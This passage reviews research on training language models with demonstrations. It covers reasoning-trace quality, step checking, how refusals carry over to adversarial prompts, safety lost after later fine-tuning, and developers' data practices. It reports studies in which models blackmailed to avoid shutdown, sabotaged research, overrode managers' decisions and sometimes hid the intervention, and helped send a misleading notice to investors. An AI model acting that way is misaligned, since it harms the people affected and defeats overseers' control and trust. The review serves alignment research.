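In another experiment, Bhambri and colleagues compared these rule-made traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and with GPT-4o mini's summaries and explanations of the R1 traces. Training on the R1 traces gave the best accuracy on every model except Qwen3 8B, and the rule-made traces gave the worst. The researchers then split 100 people into groups of 25, and each group rated one type of trace on a scale of 1 to 5. The R1 traces scored lowest (3.31) and the rule-made traces highest (4.86) on whether the reasoning helped people understand why the model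 reached its conclusion.

The ratings measure clarity, since the participants couldn't see how a model had reached its answer, and no human wrote any of the traces. Still, the result counts against judging demonstrations by how well they read. Scholars who write for human readers might produce reasoning that people find clear but that helps a model less than R1's rambling traces do.

### Better answers with worse steps

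A false step in mathematics often leads to a wrong answer, but a model can choose the right medical diagnosis while making several false claims about the alternatives. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem by training Qwen3 8B on about 20,000 traces that a DeepSeek model had written for medical examination questions. Training raised the model's accuracy from 74.7 to 84.1 per cent, measured by its most common answer across 64 attempts at each question.

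The researchers then had another model, Kimi K2.6, judge each step of one attempt per question without seeing the other steps. Excluding steps rated uncertain, the share with a factual error rose from 30.6 to 50.3 per cent after training. On the 784 questions that the audited attempts answered correctly both before and after training, it rose from 22.1 to 37.5 per cent. A developer who kept only the traces with correct answers would therefore still have kept many more false claims than before training.

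Two clinical experts checked 450 steps without knowing which model had written each one, and each expert found an increase of about 13 percentage points. Two other model judges found increases of between 8 and 14 points. The exact rates depend on the judge, but the direction of the change looks reliable.

DeepSeek's own traces had errors in only 17.3 per cent of steps, fewer than the student made before training, yet training on them raised the student's error rate. Training on a weaker teacher's traces raised it less, to 41.1 per cent. Jiang and colleagues think the student learned to write like an expert without having the knowledge to get each claim right. This resembles Schulman's argument about knowledge mismatch, which would apply equally to traces written by doctors.

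About a quarter of the increase came from the 4 per cent of training traces for which DeepSeek had seen the right answer and reasoned towards it. People who write up a solution after finding it may produce similar traces, although, unlike DeepSeek, they had to find the answer first.

Training didn't always increase errors. Mistral 7B, which began with much lower accuracy, made errors in 49.1 per cent of steps after training, down from 56.5 per cent. Errors also didn't increase on ARC-Challenge, where the reasoning is short and closely tied to the answer. Jiang and colleagues think the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked and the student model is good enough to imitate an expert's style. Moral questions seem to fit that description, because people can reach the same verdict for very different reasons.

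In a test related to faithfulness, the audit also measured the probability each model gave its eventual answer before writing any reasoning. The average was 0.75 for the untrained model and 0.64 for the trained model. The trained model was less committed to an answer in advance, which counts against the idea that it merely wrote justifications for answers it had already chosen. Its reasoning may have had more influence on its answers even as it became less accurate.

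Better evidence that demonstrations can teach valid steps comes from formal logic. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, trained two models on about 12,700 computer-generated problems with correct chains of reasoning. With only worked examples in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B produced solutions in which every step was valid 4.5 per cent of the time. After training on chains in ordinary language, that share rose to 40.9 per cent. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 10.1 to 27.6 per cent. Both trained models did better than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which scored 7.6 and 13.1 per cent without such training.

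The measure is strict, because one invalid step makes the whole solution fail. If every solution had ten steps and errors were independent, a score of 40.9 per cent would mean that about 91 per cent of individual steps were valid, and a score of 4.5 per cent would mean that about 73 per cent were. That is a large improvement, but most solutions still contained an invalid step. The share of solutions in which every step was relevant also fell after training, from 17.4 to 8.5 per cent for Llama and from 35.1 to 5.4 per cent for Qwen.

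### When the reasoning disappears

Most human-written demonstrations have no separate reasoning trace, so a reasoning model trained on them may learn to answer without reasoning first. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* by training four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no traces. They then counted how often each model still produced a complete, non-empty trace.

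On new chemistry questions, Qwen3 8B and Nemotron 7B stopped producing complete traces, but their accuracy rose to between 50 and 57 per cent, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. On school mathematics, Qwen3 8B still produced a complete trace in 60 per cent of its responses. Of those, 98 per cent were correct, compared with 80 per cent of all its responses, so it seems to have lost accuracy mainly by skipping the reasoning.

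The result depended on whether the training examples left out the reasoning section or included an empty one. Llama-R1 8B lost all its chemistry reasoning traces when the section was left out, but kept 71 per cent of them when it was empty. Qwen3 8B did better on mathematics when the section was left out, so neither format was safe for every model.

Losing the reasoning trace could also make a model less safe. In Scale AI's tests of Nemotron, switching on reasoning reduced harmful answers by more than the safety training did. Human-written refusals without traces might teach a model what to refuse but make it less likely to do the reasoning that helps it recognise harder cases.

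An easy precaution is to include an empty reasoning section but exclude it from the loss, so that the model isn't trained to leave it empty. This preserved many more reasoning traces in most of the models. Adding traces written by GPT-5 mini worked very well for Llama-R1 8B, but left Olmo 3 7B with complete traces on only 22 per cent of mathematics problems. People who supply careful answers may therefore not need to write traces as well, though a developer would have to test each model. Twist and colleagues mainly measured whether a trace was present, which is only weak evidence that it was sound.

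Fine-tuning can also make the remaining traces less faithful. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) reports that faithfulness declined in Llama 3 8B after training on common-sense and medical questions but changed little in GPT-4. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that training models to reason more briefly made them less faithful in most settings, mainly because they became less consistent across related questions. The models still usually acknowledged when a change to the prompt had influenced their answer.

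### Checking the steps

The early study *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared human-written reasoning with other ways of teaching valid steps. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind on about 7,100 grade-school problems with human-written solutions. They trained another copy on its own solutions, keeping those with the right final answer. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a checker, a second model trained to score solutions. People then looked for wrong steps in the solutions with right answers.

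| Training solutions | How the researchers selected a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, filtered by answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written, then model's own | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Human-written | Checker trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written | Checker trained on human labels for steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

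The first two models got about the same number of final answers right, but the one trained on human-written solutions made far fewer errors along the way. This is the most direct evidence that human-written reasoning can improve the validity of a model's steps. However, the other model was trained on loosely filtered self-generated solutions, not on a strong teacher's. The error rates were also noisy. For the model trained on human-written solutions, the rate was 4.8 per cent counting only the solutions that both raters faulted and 18.0 per cent counting those that either did. For the model trained on self-generated solutions, the figures were 7.9 and 31.7 per cent. Some errors were only in the wording, such as "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" in a solution whose arithmetic was right.

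Combining the two columns gives the share of all problems that a model solved without a wrong step. It was about 61 per cent with self-generated solutions, 69 per cent with human-written ones, and 83 per cent with human-written ones and the checker trained on steps. Step checking added more than the switch to human-written solutions, and it took fewer examples from people, who marked the first major mistake in 1,560 of the model's solutions. The checker could also identify doubtful answers: when the model declined the 30 per cent of problems on which the checker was least confident, wrong answers fell from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent of the problems it attempted.

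The checker that learned only from final answers did almost as well. It agreed with people's judgements of individual steps 85 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for the labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. The medical audit suggests that they were right to be cautious and that judgements of individual steps matter more in other fields. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found a checker trained on individual steps much more reliable in mathematics, but left open whether this would hold elsewhere.

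In mathematics and formal logic, good demonstrations raised the share of valid steps, but the models still wrote steps that a careful reader would reject. None of these studies supports the claim that well-reasoned demonstrations are enough to make a model logically sound. The evidence for human-written reasoning in particular comes from a single study of school mathematics. Checking steps can catch errors that remain after training, including errors in reasoning that reaches the right answer. It can't show that the reasoning is faithful, because a model can write a flawless argument that had no influence on its answer.

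For moral reasoning, a developer could ask scholars to write arguments and also to mark the first step where a model's argument fails. Marking would probably be faster than writing, and would focus the scholars on mistakes the model actually makes. But they would first have to agree on what counts as a mistake, and Uesato and colleagues' raters often disagreed even about school arithmetic.

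## Tests in situations the demonstrations did not cover

A model that refuses every harmful request in a test may have learned something general about harm, or it may have learned to recognise the kind of request in that test. Only held-out tests can show which, and published tests gradually stop being held out. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that developers fix the particular prompts that used to cause failures, and that test questions can leak into fine-tuning data. A model can then look safe on an old benchmark and still fail on new prompts.

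### Familiar and unfamiliar requests

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, measured how far refusals carry over to new kinds of prompt. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. GPT-4o wrote all the answers. They tested the model on plain harmful requests like those in training, and on four sets of adversarial prompts of kinds absent from the training data. The table shows how often the model gave an unsafe answer.

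| Training answers to harmful requests | Number | Plain requests | Adversarial set 1 | Adversarial set 2 | Adversarial set 3 | Adversarial set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 800 | 7.5% | 31.5% | 50.0% | 66.0% | 84.0% |
| Refusal only | 5,000 | 3.5% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 50.0% | 92.0% |
| Reasoning, then refusal | 800 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 72.0% |
| Reasoning, then refusal | 5,000 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 44.0% |

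With refusals only, the larger training set halved the failure rate on plain requests but raised it on three of the four adversarial sets. A developer who tested only plain requests would have seen an improvement. The number of refusals may not explain these changes, because the larger set also had 12 times as many ordinary answers, which reduced the share of refusals from 24 to 14 per cent. The larger, 70-billion-parameter version of the model failed on only 1.5 per cent of plain requests but still failed on 40 to 94.5 per cent of adversarial ones.

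Wang and colleagues blame the model's reliance on surface features that the harmful training requests share. The model can lower its loss this way because a bare refusal carries little information about what makes a request harmful. The researchers found that in the model's internal representations, plain harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones, but adversarial requests overlapped with harmless ones.

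The researchers also argue that the model already had the knowledge it needed to refuse. When they drew 64 replies to each adversarial prompt and counted a failure only if every reply was unsafe, the failure rates fell to between 5 and 32 per cent. This is a lenient standard, because a model that replies safely only one time in 20 would pass about 96 per cent of the time. But the result does show that the model could usually still refuse.

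With the larger training set, adding reasoning to the answers cut the average failure rate over the four adversarial sets from 61 to 16 per cent. GPT-4o wrote the answers in both conditions, so the improvement came from their content. Some of it may also have come from the way the model was tested, since the model trained on reasoning wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Another kind of attack still succeeded against this model 68 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the model trained only on refusals.

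### Correct conduct and the reasons for it

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They use the term "agentic misalignment" for harmful actions by a model that is working with tools towards a goal. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tools, and in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think this gap in coverage was largely responsible for Claude 4's behavior.

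The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations that resembled the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing system. It also wrote the AI's responses. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did the right thing and fine-tuned the model on them.

The researchers then had Claude respond to such scenarios under an extra instruction, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training. Claude behaved correctly in these responses too, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons.

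In a third set, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The user might have to arbitrate a copyright dispute about AI-generated content, or could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm. These conversations involve no tools and no threat to the AI, so they are much less like the tests. The table gives the average misalignment rate over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

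| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios, correct conduct with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-test scenarios, correct conduct with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, without the final rewrite | not given | 19% |

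Training on ten thousand examples of correct conduct in situations very similar to the test removed only about a third of the misalignment. Adding reasons to the examples removed most of it. The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the test.

The last row complicates the explanation. After drafting each piece of advice, Claude reread it alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, and rewrote it to fit better. Without this step, the advice barely helped, even though Claude had been instructed to follow the constitution when drafting it. In the near-test scenarios, an instruction alone had been enough. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice itself or the general quality of the answers, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test these separately.

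Claude wrote all these answers, so the experiment tests their content and quality, not whether people write better ones. It does show that training on text close to the model's own is not always best, because Claude's uninstructed responses, presumably the closest to what it would have written anyway, helped much less than the instructed ones. Familiar wording may matter more when a model only has to preserve an ability than when it has to learn a new way of responding.

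Repeating the experiment with human-written demonstrations would be practical. Three million tokens is about 2.3 million words, including prompts. Twenty people could write that in three months at 2,000 words each per working day. Having people do only the final rewrite would be faster, but the answers would then be human-edited model drafts.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covered many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on near-test scenarios did not reduce misalignment in this audit, and the model trained on advice got the best overall score. Anthropic also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on near-test scenarios. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in other ways too. Kutasov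 and colleagues call training on near-test scenarios risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of the good conduct it learned in earlier training seems to have depended on playing a familiar character.

### Demonstrations that fit several values

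Correct conduct can fail to carry over to new situations partly because many different values could produce it. A model trained on careful refusals to men who want an ex-partner's address might learn to protect people from stalking, to avoid legal trouble, or to discourage questions about former partners. All three would fit the demonstrations, but they would lead to different answers when a woman asks how to hide her own address from an ex-partner.

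Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using training conversations that expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these preferences might value things that are cheap and easy to get, favour American things, or just like those cheeses. The researchers wrote two specifications, which are documents that describe how a model should behave. One explained the preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on model-written documents discussing the first specification and another copy on model-written documents discussing the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

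The first copy then preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents alone had a weaker effect than the documents and conversations together. Li and colleagues call the added stage "model spec midtraining" because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

They applied the same method to agentic misalignment, with a specification that discusses self-preservation, including how fear of termination can distort judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were short exchanges without tools, whereas in the tests the model worked as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced.

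| Training | Misalignment, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the combined training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The method in the middle row follows the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, in which the training answers include reasoning about the specification. Without midtraining, these demonstrations removed less than a third of the misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B. Including reasons in the answers may not be enough if the model has learned little about the principles behind them.

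Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and found that the advantage of midtraining depended on that number. On Qwen3-32B, with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, training worked as well without midtraining as with it. Misalignment was then close to zero in both cases, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference. Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations with midtraining as without it to reach comparable results. These comparisons used one training run per condition, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

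Li and colleagues also tested whether rules generalise better when they come with explanations, a claim Askell and Carlsmith had made without an experiment. They expanded five rules into two specifications of equal length, one adding the reasons for each rule and the other adding more detailed rules. Both reduced misalignment compared with the five rules alone. Explanations worked better against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fault fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with explanations and to 12 per cent with extra rules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6 per cent to 0 with explanations and to 2 per cent with extra rules. This gives the claim some support, but it also suggests that detailed rules are a reasonable alternative.

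### Stress tests of midtraining

If documents can teach a model the values that demonstrations leave open, developers might need few demonstrations, and scholars could write essays instead of example answers. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the limits of this approach. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. The AI can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that shares out work fairly and never mentions cost. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 program-generated assignments in which the right crew under the charter was always also the cheapest.

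The first result agreed with Li and colleagues'. When the charter and the price later pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations, or 2 per cent, with ones that chose the cheaper crew against the charter, the rate fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, both versions of the model could still describe the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

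This doesn't necessarily mean that midtraining has a weak effect, because those 164 demonstrations, 2 per cent of the total, were the only ones that showed what to do when the charter and the price conflict. But a human-written dataset could easily contain that many contradictions, since careful people disagree and make mistakes. Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture in which 10 per cent of the demonstrations favoured the charter, 10 per cent favoured the price, and the rest fitted both. This mixture weakened the effect of midtraining whichever value the documents had taught. Scholars from different moral traditions might produce a similar mixture unless the prompts make clear which tradition an answer represents.

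Baines and colleagues next tested rules that appeared in the midtraining documents but not in the fine-tuning demonstrations. The charter has seven clauses, and the demonstrations covered five. Midtraining raised the rate at which the models followed the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. This improvement depended partly on the many midtraining documents that showed an AI applying those two clauses. When the researchers replaced these documents with general descriptions without examples, the improvement shrank in both models.

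In a second invented setting, a fictional version of Python, fine-tuning on some of the new rules made models less likely to follow the rest. The training method also mattered. For a Gemma 4 model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after SFT, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did write its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

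Most of these results come from a single training run, and a rule about crews has little of the moral content that a model absorbs in pretraining. A new principle about honesty may be easier for a model to apply than one about ships. An earlier OpenAI experiment, reported in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, used more realistic material and was also discouraging. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AIs behave well, and another copy on documents in which they behave badly. The copies differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents but scored about the same on most of the chat tests. On agentic tests, neither differed clearly from a copy trained on no such documents. OpenAI gave these models no safety training afterwards, so the experiment doesn't test the combination of documents and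 demonstrations that worked for Li and colleagues.

Reinforcement learning, which doesn't need demonstrations, may generalize more widely. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report that the model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in fields outside the training, and that the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure.

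### New scenarios and longer tasks

Success on one held-out test can also give too favourable a picture, because the next test may reveal a different fault. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, then searched for new scenarios in which frontier models would fail. In one scenario, managers have overruled an AI research agent that objected to an experiment on welfare grounds. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

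Another scenario made harmful requests look like routine office work. GPT-5.5 helped a fictional founder send investors a misleading notice, then removed a suspicious payment to the founder from the accounts. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment. A model trained to refuse openly harmful requests may miss harm that builds up over several requests that look routine.

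These rates don't measure how often models misbehave in normal use. Lynch and colleagues designed the scenarios to find failures, and developed the first one partly by testing it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twenty runs is also a small sample. Even if a model behaves well in all 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate extends to 16 per cent.

A long task gives a model more opportunities to abandon a correct decision. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, measures how often a model refuses a dangerous request at first but carries it out later in the same task. Among tasks they initially refused, Claude Opus 4.6 later carried out the request in 8 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 47 per cent and Mistral Large 3 in 60 per cent. GPT-4o initially refused in 57 per cent of tasks but later carried out the request in more than a quarter of those, so it kept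 refusing in fewer than 43 per cent of all tasks. The theory of compounding error predicts some decline, but the large differences between models suggest that training can prevent much of it. Most safety demonstrations end with the refusal, so they don't show what to do when the task continues.

### Answers that go out of date

Demonstrations can also become outdated. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, distinguish two ways this can happen. Specification staleness occurs when a developer changes its guidelines but keeps training on answers that follow the old ones. Capability staleness occurs when the answers come from an older, weaker model and teach a newer one to answer less well.

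To avoid both, the researchers at Google DeepMind trained the current model on its own answers. The model answered a plain prompt, and they trained it to give the same answer when the prompt also contained something that should make no difference, such as the user's mistaken opinion. They compared this with training on older answers to the same kinds of prompt.

The older answers were clearly worse at reducing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In almost every comparison, models trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers gave in to the user more often and scored lower on general knowledge. Results were mixed for harmful requests, where the older answers came from the previous generation of the same model family. On one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered significantly more after training on Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers than after training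 on its own. Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash wasn't outdated enough to make the results worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo also came from another company, so its unfamiliar style could explain part of the poor result on sycophancy.

None of the older answers was human-written, but specification staleness would affect human-written answers at least as much. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness before harmlessness in their answers, and it could not have updated those answers to a new policy without paying someone to rewrite them, whereas a model can produce a new set overnight. Capability staleness matters less for an expert's answer, which remains useful as long as the expert knows something the model doesn't.

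The consistency method, like self-training in mathematics, works only if the model can already answer well. The researchers removed the plain prompts that the model answered badly.

### Safety lost in later training

A model can also lose its safety training when someone fine-tunes it for another purpose, even on harmless data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on extra refusals by GPT-4o until the models gave no unsafe answers on a test of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca and repeated the test.

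| Model | Extra refusals | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after 100 harmless examples | The same, using LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% |

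A perfect score before the later training did not protect either model. Both were less safe with 256 extra refusals than with none, and even with 10,000 they still gave unsafe answers more than half the time. Adding more refusals of the same kind looks like a poor defence.

The damage was much smaller with LoRA, though it grew when the researchers used 5,000 examples. Full fine-tuning may have been unusually damaging here. It also lowered Llama's score on a general knowledge test by about 14 to 16 percentage points, which a developer would probably notice.

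The models could still refuse. After the 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero. In the Llama model trained on about 10,000 refusals, starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent without further training. The researchers also restored almost all of a damaged model's original preference for refusing by copying in the final layer's activity from its safe version.

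*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a larger experiment. The researchers fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The researchers had trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original models' internal activity. These still worked on all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests, so that model still had the information but no longer acted on it. The classifiers were less accurate on requests from other sources, so this doesn't show that the models could recognise every kind of harm.

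The five datasets also provide a little evidence about authorship, though their answers weren't about safety. Each of the seven main models was fine-tuned three times on each dataset. Alpaca's model-written answers weakened refusal in all 21 resulting versions, and Dolly's answers, written by employees of the software company Databricks, weakened it in 18. The median increase in harmful compliance was 22 points for both. The human-written mathematics solutions in GSM8K weakened refusal in only one of the seven models. General instructions seem to do more damage than narrow tasks, whoever wrote the answers. A developer who adds human-written answers of any kind to a finished assistant should therefore repeat the safety tests, and may need to mix in safety examples to preserve refusals.

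## What developers report using, and who really writes the answers

None of the experiments on safe answers compared human-written answers with model-written ones. Developers can run that comparison privately, so their choice of data may be indirect evidence of the result. Their technical reports show a clear move away from human-written answers since 2023, with a partial exception for safety. The reasons for the move are less clear, as is how much of the remaining "human" text people actually wrote.

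### From Llama 2 to Nemotron-4

Meta was unusually open about why it moved annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them. While building Llama 2's chat model in 2023, its researchers compared people's answers with the trained model's on 180 examples and were surprised to find the model's answers "often competitive". They give this as a reason for the shift in *Llama 2*. Meta eventually collected about 1.4 million comparisons, roughly 50 for every demonstration.

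For safety, Meta stopped collecting demonstrations even sooner. It switched to preference training after a few thousand safe demonstrations because the model's safe replies were often more detailed than an average annotator's. The researchers also argue that annotators vary a lot as writers, and that a model trained on their answers learns from the worst answers as well as the best. People are more consistent when they compare two answers, and they can recognise a better answer than they could write.

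These are reasonable arguments, but 180 examples is a small sample, and Meta doesn't say how often the model's answer was the better one. The model had just learned from these annotators, so it isn't surprising that it wrote about as well as they did. Meta didn't test whether a new model would learn more from this model's answers than from the annotators' answers.

By 2024, models wrote most of Meta's demonstrations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists people's prompts with model-written answers, synthetic data for particular skills, and "small amounts of human-curated data". For each prompt from a person, a recent version of the model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers, and a reward model picked the best. Meta doesn't report what share of all the answers people wrote. In the multilingual data, 2.4 per cent of examples came from human annotation, but these were mostly open-ended prompts,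 so people may have written even fewer of the answers.

The exception was safety, for which Meta says it mainly used "human-generated data" from its vendors. It told annotators to write their responses carefully and follow its guidelines. So a year after *Llama 2*, Meta still thought human-written safety answers were worth buying. But it found them prone to errors and inconsistencies, particularly where the policy was subtle, and built AI-assisted tools to check them. It then revised existing answers to fit a guideline on tone, partly by having a model rewrite them. The finished set therefore mixed human-written and edited text, and Meta reports no comparison with a fully model-written one.

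NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) is more exact, and says that models generated over 98 per cent of the data for SFT and preference training. People annotated about 20,000 items, half for SFT and half as preference ratings. If those items made up all of the remaining data, the total was at least a million. NVIDIA also used real users' prompts from a public collection. It removed those flagged as potentially unsafe from the SFT set but kept them for preference training. For those prompts, at least, the model learned what to refuse through comparisons between answers.

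NVIDIA got the first model-written answers for Nemotron from Mixtral 8x7B, a much smaller open model. It trained an early version of Nemotron on them, found that this version outperformed Mixtral, and used it to write the next set. But when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on programming answers the model had written itself, the training didn't help and sometimes made the model worse. The method worked once Meta ran the code and gave the model the errors to correct, but most safety answers have no equivalent test.

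Figures for "human annotations" can mislead. *ALMA* (2024), which presents a method for training with little human data, states that Llama 3 used millions of human annotations. That count combines prompts, responses and judgements, so it is consistent with Meta's statement that models wrote most of the answers.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer reports often leave unclear how many of the answers were written by people and how many by models. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on Ling, a Chinese model with about 300 billion parameters, says its developers rely increasingly on synthetic data. They started from one to two million examples drawn from human annotation and open-source collections. They don't say how many came from each, and open-source collections can contain model-written answers.

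A developer may also use answers from other developers' models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model promoted as "sovereign" whose training data includes an NVIDIA dataset of demonstrations that the Chinese models Qwen3 and DeepSeek helped to generate. Anyone who distributes a model trained on this dataset has to follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, so model-written answers can bring legal obligations that commissioned human answers might avoid.

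*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made the safety demonstrations for GPT-5. OpenAI used a version of deliberative alignment, in which a reasoning model that could see the relevant safety policy wrote both the reasoning traces and the answers, and a judge model removed unsafe ones. The answer can be a full reply, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that offers alternatives. Three years earlier, OpenAI had paid contractors to write InstructGPT's demonstrations.

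OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal acts. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse anything close to advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, an answer is unsafe if it would materially help someone do harm, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. A change like this makes old answers outdated, and model-written answers are quicker to replace than human-written ones. That may be one reason OpenAI uses them, although Yuan and colleagues don't mention it.

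These disclosures don't establish that frontier companies have stopped using human-written answers, though some may have. In its account, OpenAI covers only safety prompts and doesn't say whether the model that wrote the answers had itself learned from human-written ones. Anthropic's published experiments used answers that Claude wrote and revised against its constitution, but the company may use different answers to train its products.

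### What people still supply

People still write many of the prompts. When Llama 3 was weak at a mathematical skill, Meta asked people for problems that required it. NVIDIA generated most of its prompts with a model and found them easier than real users' prompts. Mixtral's answers to the generated prompts scored higher for helpfulness, presumably because real users ask for more complicated things.

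People also write the policies and scoring guides. In the reinforcement learning stage for GPT-5, one reward model scores each reply for safety and another for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product of the two:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A reply that scores 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness gets 0.45 overall, and a clearly unsafe one gets zero however useful it is. Someone has to decide what counts as unsafe and whether a good alternative counts as helpful. Much of the moral judgement that testingthewaters wants scholars to put into answers now goes into these rules.

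More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights, tried to make Llama 2 misbehave. Over several rounds of testing and retraining, the number of prompts per person per hour that made the 7-billion-parameter model misbehave fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Meta used the results as training data, so these people influenced the model even if they wrote none of its answers.

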